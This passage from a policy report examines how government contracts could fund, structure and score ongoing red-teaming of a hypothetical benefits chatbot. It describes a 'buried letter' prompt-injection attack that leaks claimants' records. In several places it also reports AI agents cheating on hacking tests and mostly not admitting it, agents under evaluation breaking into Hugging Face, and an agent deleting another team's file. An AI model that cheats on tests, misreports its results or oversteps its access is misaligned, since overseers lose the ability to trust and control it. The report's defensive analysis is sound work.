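The same terms could discourage a vendor from reporting flaws it finds itself. Under the clauses for standard products, the vendor must stop the system as soon as it becomes aware of an "AI hazard". Suppose the buried-letter flaw counts as one, and the vendor finds it and needs ten days to repair it. The vendor loses about $82,000 in fees on top of the $50,000 repair. In the earlier example, hiding the flaw cost $10,000, plus $400,000 if someone else found it, so repair was cheaper if the chance of discovery was above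 10%. With the lost fees, repair costs $132,000 and the threshold rises to about 30%. An agency could avoid discouraging reports by continuing to pay for a short period when the vendor reports the flaw first.

A buyer can also use the template's ordinary payment terms to create a holdback. It can list milestones and withhold the payment for each one until it approves the result. For example, one milestone could require the service to withstand a new round of attacks in June. The buyer may also adjust past payments if it later decides that the service didn't meet the contract. This is similar to NASA's rule for satellites, under which interim fees stay provisional until the final evaluation.

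The template's price cuts for poor service would need changes to help with security. The buyer chooses the service levels, but the ones the Digital Transformation Agency suggests are about availability, such as 99.5% uptime and restoring a failed service within three hours. A vendor paid on that basis has a reason to keep a chatbot online even while it leaks data. The buyer could add a service level for resistance to attack and exclude security shutdowns from downtime.

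If the vendor misses a repair deadline, the buyer can also have someone else do the work and charge the vendor for it. This remedy may suit ordinary software, but it is weaker for a chatbot because an outside firm, like a reseller, could only add a filter or restrict the records that the chatbot can open.

### Do these terms reach real contracts?

Agencies don't have to use either set of model terms. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the EU clauses are non-binding, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, the lawyers Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) say the Australian clauses aren't mandatory either, but expect other customers to follow them at least in part. The publication of a template doesn't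 show that any agency has used it in a signed contract or withheld money under it.

EU buyers also get little help with the parts they have to write themselves. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the official commentary doesn't properly explain how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. This is a serious weakness for continued testing because the rest of the contract sets the consequences for a vendor that fails an audit.

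British defence officials have firmer instructions but fewer ready-made contract terms. In October 2025, a member of parliament asked about testing requirements in private defence contracts for AI. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that under the ministry's directive JSP 936, AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as the ministry's own (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with its AI ethics principles, the UK Defence Journal reports. These officers can press their colleagues to follow the directive, but a vendor only has to do what its contract requires.

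CSIS finds that the directive's rules on monitoring and on renewed assurance after a model changes have not yet become concrete contract terms. The directive's wording on long-term access to data, algorithms and models is also weak. Contracts "should" consider such access, which the directive defines as recommended good practice, reserving "must" for compulsory requirements. The Ministry of Defence describes the directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development when it was published.

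The ministry's AI Model Arena, one of the newer tools, tests models before purchase in realistic missions and under adversarial conditions. If officials kept the results, they could repeat the tests after an update and see whether the new model had become easier to attack. CSIS points out that the arena is not permanent and has no defined process for passing its results to the people who monitor a system in use, and recommends changing both.

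The ministry has a practical reason to write standard clauses soon. Since April 2026 it has used a three-month process to buy software and AI, whereas contracts above £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Officials with three months to choose a vendor will have little time to write their own testing terms. They could start from the Australian rule on modifications, with an exception for urgent repairs.

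## Who should attack the system, and who should pay them?

A contract that requires new attacks after every change must also specify who carries them out. The benefits agency could have the vendor's own staff attack the chatbot, have the vendor hire an outside firm, hire a firm itself, or use a government evaluator such as CAISI. The best evidence on this choice comes from factory pollution and suggests that the vendor shouldn't both choose and pay the testers.

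### Four possible red teams

The vendor's engineers know how the filters work, can try thousands of variations cheaply, and can start repairing a flaw the day they find it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) considers internal teams useful early on, and where intellectual property or legal limits make it impractical to bring in outsiders. But if an engineer breaks the chatbot a week before a $1 million test, the finding is bad news for the vendor, and the agency may never hear of it.

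OpenAI also invites outside experts, partly to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". This helps, but OpenAI still chooses the experts, sets the scope and decides which version they attack. Ahmad and colleagues note that only a test after deployment fully represents the protections users get. Earlier versions may lack filters or the system that detects and bans abusive accounts.

A firm hired by the agency has less reason to please the vendor, but it depends on the contract for access. It needs accounts and a copy of the chatbot with invented claimants. A description of the defences would help, but the firm can work without one, as some of the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests did.

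| Who attacks | Independence | Access | Skill | Secrecy | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's staff | Weak | Complete | Know the product, but may share its designers' blind spots | The vendor knows every test and every result | Hidden in the price |
| Firm the vendor hires | Weak if it wants repeat business | Whatever the vendor allows | Specialists | The vendor usually sees the findings first | Hidden in the price |
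| Firm the agency hires | Good if it doesn't also work for the vendor | Whatever the contract secures | Specialists, if the agency can recognise them | The agency decides what the vendor learns | A visible bill, perhaps $300,000 |
| Government evaluator | Good, but open to political pressure | Deep, if the developer cooperates | High, with few staff | Can use classified attacks, but may not be able to share them | Little or nothing, but the agency may have to wait |

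### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

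Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These rules were sensible, but plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

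Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

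The researchers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, to around 5% of readings.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

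About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the group received all of it. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. Even with re-checks, they would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned to plants. Duflo and colleagues also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year.

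### How much of this applies to AI?

Red-team firms face the same conflict of interest. A firm that wants the vendor's business next year has a reason to go easy, and a short test with few findings also costs less to run. A weak test may even be easier to get away with than a false pollution reading, because the firm doesn't have to invent anything. It can run a stock list of old attacks and truthfully report that most of them failed.

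Re-checking a red team's work is harder than re-checking an inspector's. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number, but two red teams can work equally hard and find different attacks. Suppose two diligent teams each independently have a 60% chance of finding a particular attack. There is a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) that the first team misses it and the second finds it, so one missed attack is poor evidence that the first team was lazy.

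The agency could instead plant weaknesses in a test copy of the chatbot and see whether the red team reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. If the agency plants five weaknesses, a team with an 80% chance of finding each one has a more than 99% chance of finding at least two. A team that only runs a stock list of attacks, and has a 20% chance of finding each weakness, has about a one in four chance of finding at least two. These figures are illustrative and assume that finding one weakness doesn't make the others easier to find. This method checks the team's effort, but it doesn't prove that the team can invent an attack nobody has seen.

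Random assignment also requires several firms that can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the experiment's first year, but an agency may struggle to find that many firms competent to attack a language model. It could qualify three or four and choose among them at random.

The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI contracts. Factory owners knew how to pollute less, and the regulator could shut them down. A chatbot vendor may not know how to stop a whole class of attacks, and an honest test result won't change much if the contract attaches no consequence to it. Most of the plants were textile factories in two regions of one state, and Duflo and colleagues caution against assuming the same result elsewhere. The experiment is still much better evidence than anything available on who should pay AI testers. It suggests that the agency should choose the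 firm, pay it enough to do the work, and re-check some of it. If the red-teaming costs $300,000, re-checking a fifth of it would add about $60,000.

### Assessors that vendors pay

The US government often does the reverse. Under FedRAMP, its security review for cloud services, the provider hires and pays the firm that assesses it. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, describes the review of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Both still recommended the product, ProPublica reports. Kratos had also helped Microsoft through the initial authorization process and later handled its annual assessments.

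FedRAMP knew about the conflict and had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. This produced useful information, but it also shows that FedRAMP officials didn't expect the official reports to be complete. Kratos stands by its assessment, and Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

Pressure affected government reviewers too. In late 2024 they still lacked confidence in GCC High's security, but FedRAMP authorized the product, largely because agencies were already using it. An agency that wants an honest test should order it before the chatbot becomes hard to replace.

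The Pentagon uses a similar arrangement for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many of them hire an authorized firm to assess their security. The federal rule on these firms, eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, requires them to follow conflict-of-interest policies and a code of conduct. In January 2025, DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* concluded that the department had failed to implement the authorization process effectively. The auditors reviewed 11 of the 48 authorized firms and found two that had qualified without a signed agreement and code of conduct, according to Executive Gov. They recommended checking whether certified assessors worked for the firms that listed them.

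Neither case gives an error rate like Gujarat's. ProPublica investigated one unusually difficult product and relied partly on former officials, while the Pentagon's auditors checked the firms' qualifications, not the accuracy of their assessments. But both programmes rely on paper safeguards like those Gujarat already had when its auditors were misreporting more than a quarter of their readings.

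### How testers' own pay affects the result

A tester who is independent of the vendor may still not try hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem for a hypothetical AI developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The developer measures how long red-teamers need to get past its safeguards and uses the result to estimate how many criminals would give up. If the red-teamers don't try hard, the safeguards look stronger than they are.

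The paper gives several reasons why a red team might hold back. Its members may work for the developer, own shares in it, or want to avoid delaying a release. They may also get bored, especially under a contract that keeps them attacking the same chatbot for two years. The paper's hypothetical developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, bars them from holding its shares, and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. It pays bounty hunters only for successes. The paper proposes these measures but doesn't test them.

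An example shows why the mixture makes sense. Suppose a skilled tester can earn $150 an hour elsewhere, and the agency pays $5,000 for each serious finding. The search is worth the tester's time only if it produces a finding about every 33 hours or faster. If the chatbot improves until a finding takes 100 hours, the tester can expect only $50 an hour and will leave. The agency then sees no new findings and can't tell whether the chatbot is secure or everyone has stopped looking.

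A flat rate of $150 an hour keeps the tester at work but rewards careful and careless attacks equally. With $100 an hour and a $5,000 bonus, the tester can again expect $150 an hour on the difficult chatbot, but loses a third of that by not really trying. The agency still expects to pay $15,000 per finding, but it shares the risk of an unsuccessful search with the tester.

Bonuses can also encourage testers to exaggerate, so someone else should decide which findings count. Replaying each reported attack helps, since it is much easier to expose a false success than to show that a tester who found nothing didn't try hard. Prizes for the best few entries suit an occasional public round better than two years of steady testing, because contestants who fall behind have little reason to continue.

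I would be careful with the rule about dropping weak performers.

### What government evaluators already test

CAISI can do some of this testing itself. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, MeriTalk reports, and has since renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

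The agreements allow "post-deployment assessment" as well as earlier tests, but the announcement gives no schedule for later tests and describes improvements to the products as voluntary. Developers also often reduce or remove safeguards in the models they give CAISI. This helps CAISI learn what a model could do if misused, but it reveals little about whether the benefits chatbot's safeguards would stop a buried letter.

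The voluntary framework from June 2026 covers less. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, told officials to design a way for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials would select the models using a classified benchmark of their ability to hack other systems, which does not measure how easily an attacker could hijack the models themselves.

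The order contains nothing on testing after delivery. The framework might cover it, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

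Companies may have little choice about taking part. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, notes that the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government can pressure a developer, but this doesn't give the benefits agency a right to test its own chatbot.

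CAISI's small staff would probably be most useful for rechecking other testers' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. An agency could hire a firm for the main test and ask CAISI to repeat a sample of the work, or to supply the planted weaknesses. Another reason not to rely on CAISI alone is that it is industry's main point of contact in the government, so it has relationships with developers to protect.

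### Permission to attack

Hired firms and volunteers both need permission to test the system. A researcher who tries the buried letter on the public chatbot could lose their account, be sued for breaking the vendor's terms, or even be prosecuted. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Without one, careful researchers may not test a system that criminals will keep attacking.

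The June order adds to the uncertainty because it directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, and it mentions no exception for good-faith testers. The main computer crime law, 18 U.S.C. 1030, punishes access without authorization, so written permission from the system's owner is valuable protection. A 2022 Justice Department policy directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but it doesn't stop a vendor from suing.

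The agency can't authorize attacks on a hosted chatbot on its own. The vendor would also have to agree, and to get consent from the model's developer and the owner of the servers if these are other companies.

Vendors have reasonable objections to letting researchers attack their systems. A criminal could claim to be a researcher after being caught, and an attack on shared servers could expose other customers' data. Someone might also publish a working attack before the vendor can repair the flaw. Clear rules could deal with much of this by requiring testers to use invented records, stop and report if they see a real person's data, and wait for a fixed period before publishing. The period should end even if the flaw hasn't been repaired, because otherwise a vendor could keep it secret by never repairing it.

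A vendor might also object that testers who are exempt from bans will succeed where real attackers would have lost their accounts. Clymer and colleagues offer a good answer, in which a hypothetical developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. This lets the testers keep working, and the result still reflects the protection that bans provide.

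The objections are strongest for unrestricted attacks on the live service, where a mistake could expose a real claimant. The agency could let registered testers attack a separate copy freely, and promise to protect members of the public who accidentally find a flaw in the live chatbot and report it promptly.

### Who answers for damage?

Tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The White House finalised its testing framework weeks after rogue agents breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

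A red team for the benefits chatbot might use similar agents to search for attacks. Suppose one finds a working password in the test copy, enters the agency's payroll system and shuts it down for two days. The testing firm built the agent, the vendor left the password there, and the agency connected the two systems. If the contract doesn't assign responsibility, each can blame the others.

Whoever controls the test copy's outside connections should be responsible for containing the test, because they can block those connections. For a hosted chatbot, this is usually the vendor. The red-team firm should be responsible for attacks on targets outside the agreed list, and the agency should be responsible for any real records it puts into the copy. Someone also needs the authority to stop the test immediately, at any hour.

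The agency generally can't promise to pay for all damage from a test, because the Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. It can require the testing firm to carry insurance, which will raise the price of the test. For a firm with ten employees, liability capped at $2 million and backed by an insurer is worth more to an injured third party than unlimited liability the firm could never pay.

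## How can a contract measure attack results without the measure being gamed?

Suppose the agency's red team attacks the benefits chatbot for two weeks in June, and $1 million of the vendor's price depends on the result. The contract has to specify how the chat logs are turned into a number, and both the vendor and the testers may gain by influencing that number. The agency has no accepted standard to copy. Even for biological misuse, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

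### Five measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal, such as making the chatbot print another claimant's address. The agency could instead measure how many hours skilled testers need to find the first serious flaw. Or it could score the flaws they find by severity and add up the points, with perhaps ten for a leaked record and one for a rude poem. It could also measure how long the vendor takes to fix a reported flaw, or how many fixed flaws can later be exploited again.

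| Measure | What it rewards | How a vendor could distort it | How a tester could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Resisting many attacks | Block the known test prompts, or refuse more requests | Fill the list with very easy or hopeless attacks |
| Expert hours to the first serious break | Being hard for skilled people to break | Slow down the test accounts | Work slowly, or save a known attack for the first hour |
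| Findings weighted by severity | Removing the worst flaws first | Argue each severity down | Report one flaw as several |
| Time to repair | Responding quickly | Block only the reported wording | Leave out details the vendor needs |
| Share of old flaws that return | Repairs that last | Filter the exact text of saved attacks | Choose which old flaws to replay |

The success rate depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found many harmless requests in a published set of 160 that were supposed to be harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A tester paid per success would want requests like these included, while a vendor would prefer crude attacks that any chatbot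 can stop. The two sides should agree on the attack goals before the test begins.

Expert hours are a closer measure of how much work an attack takes, which is what a criminal cares about. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, expresses that work in dollars. One model's weakest area cost $24 to break, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two other models below an estimated $14,000. The work also depends on the kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

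But the time one team takes to find a break is a very noisy measure. If breaks come at random and take 20 hours to find on average, testers have a 39% chance of finding one in the first ten hours. An agency that wants to pay by this measure needs several teams working separately, which is expensive.

Time to repair is easier to measure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but it is hard to decide when the vendor has finished. The contract should measure the time from when the tester sends a working attack to when the tester confirms that the attack and a set of unpublished rewordings no longer work.

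### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. (As a shortcut, divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. If nobody tried hiding instructions in a long letter, the 300 failures are not evidence about that attack. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers had 30 ideas and reworded each one ten times, and the ten versions of each tend to succeed or fail together. They then have about 30 independent results, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

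A true rate of 1% isn't necessarily safe either. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and a patient attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

The same average can also describe very different risks. Testers might try 100 attack goals once each and succeed at one, for an average success rate of 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will achieve about 63 of them. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do, the same attacker will achieve one. The first vendor has a weakness almost everywhere, while the second has one flaw to repair. So the contract needs to require several attempts at each goal and a separate result for each goal.

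The contract also has to define a success rate the same way every time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%. The testers had sampled 392 responses per request for the first method and counted a success if any of them worked, but had sampled only one for the second. With a 1% chance of success per response, 392 responses produce at least one success 98% of the time. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent an old Llama model harmful requests with no jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests.

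### When luck decides the payment

Suppose the vendor loses its $1 million if more than 6 of 200 attempts succeed, a limit of 3%. A chatbot with a true attack success rate of 2% will let through four attacks on average, but by chance it will let through seven or more about 11% of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of 5% will stay within the limit about 12% of the time.

A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. Six successful attacks in 200 attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 1% to 6%. The agency could pay when the whole interval is below 3%, refuse when the whole interval is above it, and test again otherwise. But with only 200 attempts, it would pay only if at most one attack succeeded and refuse only if 12 or more did. A vendor with a true rate of 2% would need another test about 90% of the time.

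A retest helps if the agency combines its results with those of the first test. If the agency ignores the failed test and counts only the retest, a bad chatbot gets two chances to pass by luck.

| Payment rule | A 2% chatbot loses the payment | A 5% chatbot earns it |
|---|---|---|
| One test, at most 6 successes in 200 | 11% | 12% |
| The same, with a fresh second chance after a failure | 1% | 23% |
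| After a failure, 200 more attempts, with at most 12 successes in all 400 | 4% | 13% |
| One test, at most 30 successes in 1,000 | 1% | Under 1% |

The longest test is the fairest, but it is affordable only when a program makes the attempts. For human red-teaming, where people invent each attack by hand, the combined retest is a good compromise because the agency pays for the second 200 attempts only when the vendor fails the first test.

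The agency can also reduce the payment gradually as more attacks succeed. It could pay the full $1 million for two or fewer successes in 200 and subtract $125,000 for each additional success, so that ten or more earn nothing. The vendor would then earn about $740,000 on average with the 2% chatbot and about $150,000 with the 5% chatbot. An unlucky seventh success would cost the vendor $125,000 instead of $1 million, which matters to a small company that couldn't risk the whole sum.

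Grading also changes how much the vendor earns for each improvement. Cutting the true rate from 2% to 1% earns the vendor about $196,000 more on the graded scale and $104,000 more under the single limit. But cutting it from 5% to 2% earns $585,000 more on the graded scale and $768,000 more under the limit. An agency that mainly wants to get rid of bad chatbots may therefore prefer the limit, while one that wants to keep improving a decent chatbot should grade the payment.

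None of these rules should let a low attack success rate offset a disastrous result. If one of the 200 attempts exports every claimant's record, the attack success rate is 0.5% and the vendor earns the full payment. The contract needs a separate list of results that, however rare, stop payment until the vendor repairs the flaw.

### Secret tests and fixed budgets

The agency should keep its attacks private and write new ones for every round, because public tests can inflate scores. According to NIST, models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, blocked them from a website that hosted many benchmarks.

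With a hosted chatbot, the attack prompts stay secret only until the test begins, because every attack passes through the vendor's computers. The vendor can find the prompts in its logs and train against them, or recognise the test accounts and give them a stricter filter. To guard against training, the agency can count each new attack towards payment only once. Afterwards, it gives the vendor the attacks that worked and adds them to a collection that it replays to see whether old flaws return. To check for a stricter filter, it can also send a few attacks through ordinary accounts. If 1% of attacks succeed from the registered test accounts and 6% of similar ones succeed from ordinary accounts, the agency can ask the vendor to explain the difference.

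Rotation can also make one round harder than the last. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 4%, the chatbot may have gotten worse or the testers may have gotten better. To tell these apart, the agency can also run each round on an unchanging reference system, such as a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. If the reference system's rate doubled too, the attacks probably became harder. The comparison is rough, since some attacks work better on one model than another, but it protects an honest vendor from losing money when the agency hires a more skilled team.

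The contract should also fix how much effort goes into each round, including the number of testers and hours, the computing budget, the attempts per goal, and what the testers know about the defences. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting such details with every result. It cites UK tests of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the models' computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI has an interest in how budgets are set, since a limited one can make its safeguards look stronger, but it acknowledges that tests with too small a budget can miss how severe an attack could be.

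An agency must also decide whether to fix the budget in attempts or in dollars. A fixed number of attempts makes rounds easier to compare, but a fixed sum will buy more automated attacks as AI gets cheaper, as it will for criminals. The agency could base the payment on a fixed number of attempts and spend a fixed sum on extra attacks, using the results of those only to guide repairs.

### Who decides whether an attack worked?

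When a test involves thousands of attempts, testers usually have another AI model grade the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such graders with human judgements of 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under attack. An automated grader had marked all of these answers as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

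The sample included attacks that make thousands of attempts and keep whichever ones the grader scores highest, so they find the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A panel of graders didn't solve the problem, because the graders were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. Newer graders may be better, but an agency would still be unwise to let one decide a $1 million payment without checking its results.

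Even a fairly good grader can ruin a test when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

observed rate = *T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *F* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Suppose *a* is 2%, *T* is 90% and *F* is 3%. The observed rate is 4.7%, more than double the true one, and mostly consists of false alarms. A vendor that should fail the 200-attempt test 11% of the time would fail it about 84% of the time.

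Graders can also make more mistakes on one vendor's chatbot than on another's, perhaps because one chatbot writes longer refusals. Two equally safe chatbots would then get different scores, and a grader's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. The agency has to check the grader on answers from the chatbot it is paying for.

In the example, the grader would mark nine or ten of the 200 attempts as successes, and a person can read all of those in a morning. The person should also read a random sample of the attempts marked as failures, since a vendor has no reason to complain about successes the grader missed. It is better still to choose goals that a program can verify, such as whether a planted fake address appears. Even then, someone should look for answers that give the address in code or spell it out in words.

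AI agents that carry out the attacks need checking too, because they may cheat. An agent told to extract a planted address could find it in the test's own configuration files and report that it broke the chatbot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 1,518 records of 22 models attempting hacking tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it. Explicit prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure reduced cheating a good deal but didn't end it, and four models cheated more. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a separate British test of hacking tasks also cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The agency therefore can't rely on the attacking agent's own account, and someone has to read the record of each successful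 attack before the vendor loses money over it.

### A chatbot that refuses everything

The easiest way to get an attack success rate of zero is to refuse every question. A less obvious version is a filter that rejects any message longer than a page, which would stop the buried-letter attack but also block many claimants with complicated cases. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for safeguards, addresses this by measuring both whether models prevent harmful answers and whether they still give helpful ones.

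The agency can do the same with a set of perhaps 500 legitimate requests. Some should look a little like attacks, such as a long letter from a claimant, a question about the claimant's own record, or a message from a fraud victim that quotes the fraudster. The testers run the set before and after each security repair, and the vendor earns its payment only if the number of properly answered requests falls by no more than an agreed amount. The agency should count proper answers instead of refusals. Otherwise, a vendor could have the chatbot reply "please call our office", which isn't quite a refusal but doesn't help the claimant.

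If a chatbot answers 95% of 500 requests properly in December and 93% of 500 different requests in June, the difference could easily be chance. Running the same requests on both versions makes the comparison more precise and lets testers read the ones the June version no longer answers properly. The test requests should also stay private, or the vendor could exempt them from its filter.

### Could Gray Swan's tracker carry a payment?

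An agency might avoid much of this work by relying on a public score. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, the company that runs the red-teaming competitions, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests covering 78 models. The tracker has several features that a payment measure needs, because Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private and runs the tests on new releases.

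The result that drew the most attention was the rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

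A gap that large can't be luck, but smaller differences might be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If a contract required a rate below 5%, Opus 5.5 would pass, even though its true rate could be well above the limit. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but like the ten rewordings of one attack, these repeats add less information than new tasks would.

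The cheating rate also doesn't measure resistance to attack. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to planted instructions, the threat that worries the benefits agency. An agency that paid for low cheating could push its vendor towards a model that is easier to hijack. Paying for one measurable task carries this risk, which the tracker's other scores reveal in this case.

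The definition of cheating also affects the rate. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was supposed to show its ability at chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but a vendor about to lose $1 million would argue that the original task was unclear.

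Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings they can cite when they release a model. Government payments tied to the public scores would make those scores more valuable to Gray Swan's customers, although the private sales don't mean the scores are biased. Gray Swan can also change its tests. It already has a second version of its benchmark for planted instructions, so a contract that relied on the scores would have to name a version and provide for its retirement.

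Like tests on USAi, the tracker covers models but not an agency's own connections. A reseller could lose money because of a model it can't change, or earn a bonus while its own badly designed connection leaks addresses. A large payment therefore shouldn't depend on the tracker. It is more useful for choosing between bidders, where the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is informative whatever the exact definition. Its results could also prompt the agency to test its own system, for example when a new version of the vendor's model scores clearly worse on planted instructions than the version it replaces.

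## Where would the money for continued testing come from?

When the benefits agency signs its contract, Congress has usually provided money for the first year only, so the agency can't simply promise to pay for red-teaming in the third year. Budget law allows several ways to arrange the later tests, which differ mainly in how easily someone can cancel them.

### What annual money can buy

An agency can commit annual appropriations only during one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Committing money, for instance by signing a contract or exercising an option, is called obligating it. Under the bona fide needs rule, an agency may obligate annual money only for a genuine need of that year. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2013) explains how the rule applies to services.

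A severable service, such as window cleaning, meets a continuing need, and the agency gets its full value each time someone performs it. It counts as a need of the year in which the work happens. A nonseverable service, such as a study of psychological problems among Vietnam veterans, is a single undertaking that delivers its full value only when it is finished. The agency charges the full cost to the year in which it orders the work, even if the work continues into the next. A red team that attacks the chatbot every week looks severable, while a two-week exercise that ends in a report is probably nonseverable.

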